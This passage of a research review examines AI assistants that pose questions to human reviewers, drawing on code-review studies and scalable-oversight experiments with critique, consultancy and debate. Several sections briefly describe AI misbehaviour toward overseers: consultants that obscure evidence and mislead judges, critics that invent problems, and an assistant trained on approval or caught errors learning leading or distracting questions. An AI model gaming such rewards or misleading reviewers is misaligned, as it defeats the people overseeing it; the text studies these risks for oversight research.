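Asking the system for more questions lowered their average quality. On average, 37.5% of questions earned the top rating when the system had to write one per explanation, 32.5% when it had to write two, and 21.7% when it had to write three. This equals about 0.38, 0.65 and 0.65 top-rated questions per explanation, so asking for a third question did not produce more top-rated ones.

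These questions went to the AI under review, but an assistant could show any contradiction to the reviewer or ask the reviewer the same question. However, a model can be consistently wrong. If a chatbot's training data never mentioned the Bayonne Bridge, it may give the same wrong answer no matter how often the assistant asks.

### Choosing among the candidates

Any of these methods can produce more questions than a reviewer has time for. A simple rule estimates what each one is worth:

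value = p × q × L − c

Here p is the chance that the work contains the flaw, q is the chance that the question leads the reviewer to it, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the time needed to check. The table applies the rule to three questions about an AI-written budget. The figures are invented, and losses and times are in minutes.

| Question | p | q | L | c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
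| "Do the monthly figures add up to the annual total?" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 600 | 10 | 38 |
| "Does the lease allow the rent to rise this year?" | 0.01 | 0.50 | 6,000 | 20 | 10 |
| "Are you confident?" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 600 | 1 | 2 |

All three questions are worth asking if the reviewer has half an hour. If there is less time, it makes more sense to compare their value per minute of checking, which is 3.8 for the totals, 0.5 for the lease and 2 for the general question. But suppose the general question could only reveal the same mistake as the question about totals. Once the reviewer has checked the totals, there is a 2% chance that the mistake is there and still undetected, and asking "Are you confident?" is worth 0.02 × 0.05 × 600 − 1 = −0.4 minutes. Systems therefore can't score each question separately and ask the top few.

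The value of q should also include only what the question adds. If the reviewer would find the wrong total 70% of the time without the question, q falls from 0.80 to 0.10. The question then takes more time than it saves, unless the reviewer would have spent most of those ten minutes checking the totals anyway.

These probabilities are hard to estimate. The lease question is worth asking only if p is above 0.67%. If the true rate is 1%, the usual sample-size formula implies that an organisation would need to check more than 5,000 budgets to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from that threshold. q depends on the reviewer, since the same question will not help an accountant and a trainee equally. Researchers can measure q by planting mistakes, but these may be easier to find than real ones.

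Relying on the assistant's own estimate of p raises a problem for the reviewer's independence. If the assistant has misread the lease and thinks the rent is fixed, it will set p near zero and never ask about the rent. The reviewer then gets no help with the mistakes the assistant missed. Reserving some questions for randomly chosen passages partly fixes this.

Some developers use a ranked list of criteria instead of probabilities. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes MAIKE, a system that helps students improve their essays. A language model selects one question from a pool using these criteria, in order of priority: relevance to a weakness it has diagnosed, whether the student can answer without outside research, scope, avoiding repetition, Socratic form and clarity. These criteria suit an essay, but the second would count against asking about other steel arches, because few reviewers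 could answer that from memory.

The five traits that the spine specialists wanted in a question can also serve as a checklist. A question that fits the case is more likely to concern a real flaw, which raises p. One that is answerable and goes beyond the reviewer's routine has a higher q. Good timing can also raise q, for example when the question arrives before the reviewer has settled on an answer. A question that doesn't demand too much keeps c low. But neither this list nor MAIKE's includes the size of the loss, L, so a question could meet every criterion and still be about something trivial.

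### How to word the question

The same doubt about the bridge sentence can lead to very different questions.

| Choice | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Open or yes/no | "Which steel arches were open in March 1932, and how long were they?" | "Was any other steel arch longer in March 1932?" |
| Neutral or leading | "How does its span compare with those of other steel arches of the time?" | "Isn't there a longer steel arch near New York?" |
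| About evidence or confidence | "What source lists the spans of steel arches in 1932?" | "How confident are you that it was the longest?" |

Villa and colleagues used yes-or-no questions because they are quick to answer and a program can easily score the replies. But a reviewer can answer "no" to the yes-or-no question in the table without looking anything up. The open version requires a list, so an unsupported answer is harder to give and easier to notice.

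The leading question would probably expose this mistake most often, because it nearly gives the answer away. It would also do the most harm if the assistant were wrong. Fischer and colleagues warn that questions can steer people towards a bad decision, and the measured effects of suggestive wording support their concern. Designers should also watch for hidden assumptions. "How much longer was the Bayonne Bridge?" assumes that the bridge was longer, which is what the reviewer needs to check.

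A neutrally worded question can still reveal the assistant's opinion if the assistant only asks when it has doubts. Suppose 10% of sentences are false, and the assistant asks about 90% of the false ones and 30% of the true ones. A reviewer who sees that a sentence has a question can infer, before reading the question, that the sentence has a 25% chance of being false rather than 10%. If the assistant asked about every sentence, reviewers could infer nothing from the presence of a question, but they would have far more to read.

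Questions about confidence are easy to generate, but they don't direct the reviewer to anything specific to check. The programmers' misplaced confidence in faulty code suggests that the answers also reveal little. These questions may still be useful if they give the reviewer a chance to say "I don't know".

### Training a system to ask well

*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to imitate questions that scientists had written while reviewing papers for a machine-learning conference. The model picked up the reviewers' phrasing and tone, but its questions remained shallow.

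The team then had experts rate 572 questions on whether each one took thought to answer, cited specific evidence from the paper and addressed its content. They trained a second model to predict these ratings and used its predictions to reward the model that asks questions. People gave the resulting model, IntelliAsk, an average of 0.66 out of 3 for its questions. The scientists' own questions scored 1.57, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.80, and an open model of the same size without this training scored 0.05. Ratings therefore seem to be a better guide than imitation, but they measure how good a question looks to an expert. Sharma and colleagues did not measure whether the questions exposed mistakes in the papers.

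Rewarding questions that reviewers like could even remove the most valuable ones. The question about the budget's totals reveals a mistake in 8 of every 100 budgets. In the other 92, the reviewer spends ten minutes on it, finds nothing, and may well rate it a waste of time. Reviewers who overlook a mistake also won't know that the question pointed to it. A system trained on approval might learn to shift attention to side issues, as the advice that people liked most in the fact-checking experiment did.

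Developers could instead reward a system for the results of its questions. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) does this for arguments. A model writes arguments for and against a claim, a separate model scores them, and a fixed procedure combines the scores into a rating of the claim. The reward depends on how that rating compares with the known truth. For a system that asks questions, the reward would depend on how a person's judgment compares with the known truth.

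To earn such a reward, a system would have to find the flaw and also ask a question that helps the reviewer see it. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains an AI critic in two stages, first to detect errors and then to give feedback that leads another model to correct them. In one of its examples, the critic found the error after the first stage but gave such poor advice that the revised answer was still wrong. A question about the right passage can fail in the same way if it is too vague to show the reviewer the problem.

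If developers rewarded the assistant only for the errors that reviewers catch, it would soon learn to ask leading questions, since "Isn't there a longer steel arch near New York?" works better than a neutral question whenever the assistant is right. To discourage this, developers would need to also train it on sound work and work that it has misread, and penalise questions that lead reviewers to the wrong judgment. They would also need to reduce the reward according to how much time each question takes.

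If this kind of training needed 10,000 trial questions and human reviewers took five minutes to check each one, they would spend more than 800 hours on them. Another language model could play the reviewer at much lower cost, but the assistant might then learn to ask long, demanding questions that a tired person would skip.

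## Do questions help people who review code?

In code review, a programmer reads a proposed change to a program, comments on it, and approves it or asks for more work. None of the experiments discussed below compared questions with verdicts for code review. They mostly tested AI comments that name specific problems, so their evidence about questions is indirect. Reviewers who start from such comments tend to look less at the rest of the code. Questions might or might not have the same effect.

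Reviewers look for bugs, but they also want to know what the code does and why its author wrote it that way. If a line puzzles them, they ask the author. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that this stops working when an AI wrote the code. The reviewer has no colleague to ask, and at best gets a transcript of the model's reasoning, which may not be accurate. AI-written changes also tend to be larger, and the risky parts are written as confidently as the harmless ones.

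### One bug and four kinds of help

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to stop payments from failing when the connection is poor. The agent writes this:

```
for attempt in 1, 2, 3:
    reply = charge_card(customer, amount, timeout = 10 seconds)
    if reply arrived:
        return reply
report "payment failed"
```

If the payment company charges the card but its reply gets lost, the code treats the missing reply as a failure and sends the request again, so the customer pays twice. The usual fix is to send the same identifying number with every attempt, which lets the payment company recognise a repeat and charge only once.

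| Form of help | What the reviewer sees | What it draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Not safe to approve." | The change as a whole |
| Critique | "A retry can charge the customer twice, because the attempts share no identifying number." | The missing number |
| Leading question about the wrong line | "Isn't ten seconds too short a timeout?" | The timeout |
| Neutral question | "What happens if the first request succeeded but its reply was lost?" | The order of events between the shop and the payment company |

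The question about the timeout could do harm. Raising the timeout to 30 seconds will prevent the double charges caused by slow replies, but a lost reply will still cause one. The bug will then be rarer and harder to notice, and the reviewer will have a reason to think it is fixed.

The neutral question doesn't say that anything is wrong, and the reviewer can answer it by following five lines of code. But an assistant can only ask it after thinking of the lost reply, and by then it could have written the critique instead. The question has an advantage if the assistant is mistaken. For example, `charge_card` may already add an identifying number in another file that the assistant didn't read. A reviewer who trusts the critique will add a redundant safeguard, while one who tries to answer the question may open the other file and find that the code is safe.

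An assistant with only a vague suspicion could ask a broader question, such as "How does the code tell a failed payment from a slow one?" Such a question requires less insight from the assistant and more from the reviewer.

### Starting from the AI's comments

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in short Java and Python programs and had 29 professional developers review them. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4), and some from a list of every planted problem, which the developers believed an AI had found. Developers could keep, change or delete the comments they received and add their own.

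| | No AI comments | ChatGPT's comments | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT had reported. Their reviews were longer as a result, but most of the extra problems were minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the planted problems at 2.2 and ChatGPT's other findings at 1.6. ChatGPT missed some serious bugs, including one in a program that used base 8 instead of base 16 to write hexadecimal numbers.

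Developers who started from ChatGPT's comments added few planted problems of their own. The comments already covered 42% of these problems on average. If the developers kept all of those, they found only another 8%, or about one in seven of the problems that ChatGPT had missed. Developers working alone found half of all the planted problems. If they would also have found half of the ones ChatGPT missed, a separate human review combined with ChatGPT's would have caught

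42% + 0.5 × 58% = 71%

This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians and because the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too. It still shows how much an organisation could lose if reviewers read the AI's comments first. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the comments only after reviewers finish their own inspection.

The AI's comments also did not make reviews faster, even when the list was complete and correct, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The differences in the table are not statistically significant.

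The experiment had only 24 reviews in each setting, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT's comments had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted problem, but the margin of error runs from about halving those odds to doubling them. The programs were also short, and none of the developers knew them beforehand.

AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source software in which people later confirmed a bug. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on private company code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the wider project. Better comments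 are less risky to rely on, but they may also lead reviewers to search less for what the AI missed.

One way to keep reviewers looking at all the code is to have the AI respond only when they ask it something. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues built such an assistant at the Swedish company WirelessCar, partly in response to Tufano's findings (*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, 2025). Ten employees tried it, along with a version that began with a summary and a list of possible problems. They generally preferred the second version, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The researchers did not measure which version helped people catch more bugs, and the meal experiment showed that preference is weak evidence of that.

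### The questions that review tools write

Programmers often phrase review comments as questions, and tools trained on those comments do the same. *Interrogative Comments Posed by Review Comment Generators* (Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh) compared human and generated comments using five years of reviews from Gerrit, an open-source project that makes code-review software. Questions made up 39.9% of the human comments. The median for three tools built for code review was 15.6%. Questions appeared in 47.7% of the comments from LLaMA2 and 65.3% of those from DBRX, both general language models.

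The researchers then sorted a sample of the questions by purpose, with GPT-4 in place of DBRX.

| Purpose of the question | People | Specialised tools | GPT-4 | LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a change | 63.1% | 40.0% | 14.5% | 13.6% |
| Request information | 23.3% | 56.8% | 72.9% | 84.1% |
| Make a point (rhetorical) | 8.7% | 3.2% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Raise a hypothetical scenario | 4.9% | 0% | 12.7% | 0% |

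Most human questions were therefore polite suggestions. One reviewer asked whether the author could replace some code with a particular sorting command, and included the command. This is close to a critique on the scale from silence to verdict. The tools mostly asked for context, such as why the author had made the change. Those questions may help the tool, or show that it is confused, but they don't point to a likely bug.

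Kazemi and colleagues recommend giving machine-written questions low priority and using the tools for technical comments, for instance on error handling. This advice is sensible for requests for information but less convincing for hypothetical scenarios, since "What happens if the first request succeeded but its reply was lost?" is one of these. Such scenarios were more common among GPT-4's questions than among people's, although the counts are small (21 of 166, against 5 of 103). Questions about error handling were also much more common from both language models (14.5% and 20.5%) than from people (2.9%), and the payment bug is a mistake in error handling.

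The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and they received only a fragment of the code. The instructions to the language models included two sample comments, one a question and one a statement, which may have influenced how often they asked questions. No developer answered any of the questions, so the study cannot show whether the questions helped anyone find a bug. The tools also addressed the code's author, not a reviewer.

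More recent tools seem to do the opposite. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, using a language model to classify the first comment in each. More than 95% of comments by AI agents proposed an improvement or reported a defect. Human reviewers sought to understand the change in 31% of their comments on human-written code, as when one asked why the author was removing a component. These conversations had the most back and forth, and 69% continued beyond the first comment. Nobody replied in about 86% of the conversations an AI agent started.

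The two studies are compatible. Kazemi's team counted anything phrased as a question, and many of those questions were suggestions. The newer agents can also read the rest of a project, so they have less need to ask for context. But Zhong and colleagues think agents now ask too few questions. They suggest that when the purpose of a change is unclear, an agent should ask the author to explain it before proposing anything.

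Projects adopted only 16.6% of the agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Tufano's developers, by contrast, kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT reported, but they only had to leave a comment in place. An author who adopts a suggestion has to change the code and deal with any consequences. People may scrutinise an AI's comment more when they must act on it.

### What reviewers of AI-written code are missing

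When an AI writes code, a person has usually asked for it, and a reviewer could question that person. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people who request code from an AI know that code. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java program themselves and produced another with a language model. The researchers then planted errors in both programs, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find them.

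| Code | Planted errors found | Average time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Produced with a language model | 80.0% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

People who had used the model knew the resulting code less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a stranger would. Reviewers are normally strangers to the code, and participants in that position also marked correct code as faulty more often (12.7% of their marks, against about 3% for the other two programs). Several participants said that their own mistakes while programming had taught them where to look for errors. Questions are still worth asking because a reviewer of AI-written code has not made those mistakes, and a question about a specific failure might partly make up for that.

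Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code does not seem to be enough to make them read it more thoroughly. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer for the most complex one. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading. Many participants believed that they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The study did not measure how many bugs they found.

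Fourteen of the 32 used the prompt in their review, and some of them checked whether the code met the requirements in the prompt. They were in effect asking themselves a question, but it would not expose the double charge, because the shop asked for payments that would still go through on a poor connection and the agent's code retries them as requested. The prompt doesn't mention the lost reply, so the reviewer has to think of it or have someone else raise it.

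Reviewers say they want to reason about critical cases. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For AI-written changes, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through such cases, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. They relied less on tests for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If they could not resolve a doubt in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one.

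An assistant that asks about critical cases would fit these preferences better than one that gives a verdict. However, the survey relies on what people say they do, and participants in the eye-tracking study described themselves as more careful than their eye movements suggested.

### Socratic review prompts

Some programmers already use assistants that ask questions instead of giving answers. One example is skills.sh's *socratic-review* (2026), a set of instructions for a coding agent. The agent first studies the code without comment and lists the problems by severity, with a repair for each. It must not show this list to the user. It then asks questions that lead the user to find the problems, and uses the list to decide what to ask about next and whether to approve or redirect the user's ideas.

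In this design, the agent doesn't tell the user its verdict but still uses it to choose every question. If the agent's list starts with the timeout and omits the lost reply, the user will get a series of questions about the timeout. The user can't see the list, so they can't tell that it is wrong or incomplete. A written critique at least shows what the agent believes. The instructions could reduce this risk by having the agent show its list at the end.

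The page records 23 installations, which suggests little use but doesn't show whether the method helps people find bugs. None of the studies above tested a prompt like this or randomly assigned reviewers to receive questions or verdicts. OpenAI's experiments with AI code critics also used critiques.

Researchers could easily extend Tufano's experiment by turning each of the AI's comments into a neutral question about the same line and giving the questions to a fourth group, but they would need more reviewers. Each setting in the original gave reviewers 96 chances to find a planted problem (24 reviews with an average of four problems). Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of problems found would take at least four times as many chances.

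Such a trial should measure effort directly as well as ask about it, because questions could tire reviewers without their noticing. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 novice programmers read code with and without a chatbot while pressing a button whenever a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated. They reacted 11.2% more slowly with the chatbot, a sign of greater mental load, but did not rate the work as harder. They also did not understand the code measurably better, although most scores were too high to leave much room for improvement.

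### Should people still review code?

If AI agents review code well enough, it may be better to stop requiring human review than to help human reviewers. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can now find defects, enforce style and spread knowledge about a project at lower cost than people can. He cites research in which developers at large organisations spent 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and a study at Microsoft in which reviewers rarely caught deep logical bugs.

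Monperrus argues against combining AI authors with human reviewers because agents produce code faster than people can read it, so changes pile up. He also argues that real scrutiny takes so much effort that reviewers approve code that looks right and passes its tests, which gives a false sense of safety. He would let agents approve most changes. People would decide only when an agent is uncertain or the stakes are high, including for new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

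The complaint about superficial approval could also be an argument for questions, if a good question makes careful review easier. The complaint about volume does not support them, because questions take reviewers more effort than verdicts do, and an organisation that receives hundreds of AI-written changes a day cannot have people think hard about each one. Questions are therefore better suited to the high-risk changes that Monperrus would still send to people.

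The benchmark by Yang and colleagues supports both sides of this debate. The best agent caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and that were found only later, but it missed 20.4% of the bugs that reviewers had caught. These figures show that people and agents miss different bugs, and the researchers conclude that people should stay involved. The figures can't show whether people or agents are better, because the researchers built the collection from bugs that people had found, either during review or later. They also don't measure false alarms.

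Monperrus concedes that an agent may approve a faulty change without expressing doubt. His main remedy is to require agreement among several independent agents, preferably based on different models. If two agents each missed 28% of bugs and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only about 8%. Yang and colleagues gained far less from using several agents, an improvement of 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Agents from different companies might do better, but models' mistakes overlap, which limits the improvement.

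It also matters who decides which changes are risky. Monperrus lists bug fixes among the routine changes that agents could approve alone. The payment retry could easily be submitted as a short bug fix for customers whose payments fail. Yang and colleagues found that agents are worse at catching bugs in changes meant to fix other bugs. If the agent that sorts the changes misses the problem of the lost reply, no person will see the code, so questions can't help.

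In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, similar to the rate for human-written changes. However, about 40% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

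## What do scalable-oversight experiments show about helping human judges?

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. In a typical experiment, someone who knows little about a subject gets some kind of help in judging a more knowledgeable model's answer. The researchers already have the right answer from experts, so they can measure how often the judge finds it. Most of these experiments tested arguments, critiques or evidence, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of asking questions. In one experiment, people who received an AI's questions judged no better than people who received no questions.

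The table shows the main methods, applied to the false sentence about the Sydney Harbour Bridge.

| Method | What the judge gets | For the bridge sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | An AI's statement of a specific flaw | "The sentence overlooks a longer bridge." |
| Consultancy | One AI that argues for an answer the researchers assign, right half the time | A case for "accurate" or for "inaccurate", depending on the assignment |
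| Open consultancy | One AI that argues for the answer it would choose itself | A case for "accurate", if that is the AI's own answer |
| Debate | Two AIs that argue for opposite answers | Both cases |

In many versions of consultancy and debate, the judge can also question the AIs. This is the reverse of question-asking assistance, in which the AI questions the person.

### Critics, consultants and debaters

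Saunders and colleagues tested AI critics on summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues tested one called CriticGPT on computer code in 2024. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critiques helped people find flaws, but the critics sometimes made up problems. Jain and colleagues add that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

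Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates in 2022 failed to improve people's answers about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the consultant caused many of the judges' errors under consultancy by obscuring the relevant evidence.

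Two 2024 studies added reasons for caution. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges and found that debate consistently helped them only when the debaters had information the judges lacked.

Consultancy is also easy to beat. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right half the time, because researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer in half the cases. Real assistants are usually right, so agreeing with them works much better. If an AI is right 75% of the time, a debate that brings judges to 70% improves on consultancy but is worse than accepting the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no published experiment in which people judging a modern model did better with another method than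 with open consultancy.

### Debates with human judges since 2025

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical of it. Each judge gave a first answer, then had three rounds with either two opposed AIs or a single consultant, whom they could question. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

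Being able to question the consultant did not stop it from misleading judges. In 140 sessions, the consultant argued against a judge's right answer, and the judge kept that answer in 49% of them (relative self-reliance). In another 83, it argued against a wrong answer, and the judge switched to the right one in 75% (relative AI reliance). The corresponding figures for people who saw only a verdict on hotel reviews were 72% and 30%. The tasks were different, but an AI that argues its case seems to change people's answers much more often, whether it is right or wrong.

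Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person judged one pair of statements, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This result is weaker than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of its gain may be a drift back towards chance. Judging from the percentages, the debate group also had only about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80. With so few people, the 9-point gap between the groups at the end could easily have arisen by chance.

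Discussing the debate with other judges didn't help either. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussions and 62.2% after. The judges' confidence was more informative than that of the programmers who had left faulty code in place. Debate judges were right in 61% of all their answers, and in 74% of those they gave with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

The debates affected language models differently. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers who train a question-asking assistant on simulated reviewers therefore can't assume that people will respond to its questions as the simulated reviewers do.

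### Does it help to question the AI?

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found little support for that explanation. On factual exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On questions about a long text, the number of messages made no difference.

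People may have simply answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, while the model gets 65% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person scores

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%

and with the model

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 75.5%

The person and the model together do better than either alone, even though the person never judges whether the model's output is true. This advantage disappears once the model has all the information the person has. The reanalysis doesn't show that asking more questions misled anyone, because people probably asked more when they found the task harder.

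Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which this strategy would be less useful. They chose contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, because most people know little about them. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers selected the questions so that the model was right on three of each participant's four. They told participants that the model was usually right, and passed on the questioning techniques that had seemed useful to Bowman's participants.

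Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. This works like a one-round debate and makes people consider the opposite.

| | Questioned the model only | Read arguments for both answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Increase in the odds they gave the model's answer | About 5 times | About 3 times |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

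Questioning the model raised accuracy from 55% to 71% across both groups, but participants would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer. The arguments made people defer to the model less and helped them when it was wrong. However, the arguments' 4-point advantage in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

The arguments also worsened calibration, the match between people's confidence and how often they were right. The Brier score measures this by penalising confidence in wrong answers. People who hadn't read the arguments trusted the model more, which improved their score because the model was right three times out of four. With a less accurate model, people who had read the arguments might have scored better.

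Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly in earlier testing, and 72 of the 192 participants answered theirs correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model supported the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, combined several of its replies to find the answer, or did both. Skilful questioning therefore overcame the model's mistake in about a fifth of the 192 cases. This would be harder with a model that was consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive, because it would contradict itself less.

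### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people judge better when they see what an AI found but not what it concluded. Their assistant checked each of the 1,918 sentences 50 times. Its verdict was the most common rating, such as "accurate", and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that rating.

People received the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The researchers then tested whether the AI could still help people with these sentences. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, worked with no help or with one of nine kinds of assistance. The table shows the share of individual ratings that were right in four of these groups.

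| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasons and a verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two such outputs with opposite verdicts | Little change | Little change | 64.9% |

The 45% is a rough calculation from the other figures in its row. Showing people reasons along with a verdict helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, which is clear over-reliance. People also over-relied on a verdict shown with a confidence score. When they saw only the verdict, the harm was not statistically significant.

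Showing people only the evidence helped them when the AI was right and didn't harm them when it was wrong. It was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It did significantly better than a verdict with a confidence score, but its 3.5-point lead over evidence with reasons and a verdict could be due to chance.

The break-even formula for verdicts and questions also applies here, if m is the share of sentences that the AI rates wrongly. Compared with the full output, evidence alone costs about 7 points of accuracy when the AI is right and gains about 19 when it is wrong, so

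m* = 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.19) ≈ 27%

The AI was wrong on 39.5% of the 280 hard sentences, so evidence alone was the better choice for those. Over all 1,918 sentences, it was wrong on only 12.3%. If people had reviewed all of them and responded in the same way, they would have done better with the AI's verdict and reasons. The best form of help therefore depends on which cases an organisation sends to people.

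One group saw the AI's search results without the selected quotations and was 68.7% accurate, about the same as with no help. Neither this group nor the evidence group saw a verdict, so hiding the verdict can't explain why evidence helped. The benefit seems to have come from the AI's choice of passages, which made the sentences easier to check.

Relying on quotations the AI found may be less safe than these figures suggest, because the researchers counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even though it may sometimes have found good quotations and misread them. The experiment doesn't show how well people would judge if the quotations themselves were misleading.

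The opposed outputs caused no over-reliance, but they didn't help raters when the AI was right. They contained twice as much text as any other kind of help, and raters may have ignored them. Paying raters for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance on the AI's verdict and reasons, although a higher payment had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment.

Jain and colleagues then repeated the evidence condition with 264 people and took a majority vote for each sentence. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences. The table shows each approach's accuracy on the full set.

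| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on the 280 hard sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw evidence on the 280 hard sentences | 91.3% |

The last step looks small because people rated only 15% of the sentences. On those sentences, the evidence group's vote was 13 points more accurate than the unaided vote. But the follow-up was open to people who had taken part before, so practice may have contributed. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so accuracy may be slightly lower on new sentences.

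By the third round, raters without help had improved with practice, from 67.3% to 74.1% correct on the hard sentences. That was almost as good as the 75.1% that individual raters had achieved with evidence in the follow-up. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw the AI's reasons, verdict and confidence did worse than those without help, at 70.0%. An organisation would therefore need to keep testing its assistant as its reviewers improve.

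*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports treating evidence and explanations as different kinds of help. People checked AI-generated answers against a document. Some were also given relevant passages, some were given an AI's explanation, and the rest had only the document. Both kinds of help made people more efficient, but those who read explanations relied more on the answers and were worse at spotting incorrect ones.

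### A direct test of questions

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues tested questions as a form of assistance. They hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. For each one, participants made a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. GPT-4 was right on three quarters of the questions. Half the participants also received six questions GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

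One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about being able to do nothing but cry at a funeral. The two options differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, and its first two questions were about what each word meant. A note beside each question gave its priority and the reason for it.

Reviewers judged GPT-4's answer either with an assistant that asked probing questions or with no assistant. The experiment didn't include an assistant that gave a verdict on the answer.

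Participants given the AI's questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. The margin of error is about 2 points, so any benefit must have been small. The study ran in two waves. In the first, the group with questions did significantly worse, at 72% against 74%. In the second, that group scored 75% against 74%. By then the researchers were paying $15 for each right answer and letting people stop once they were sure, but the second wave was also smaller.

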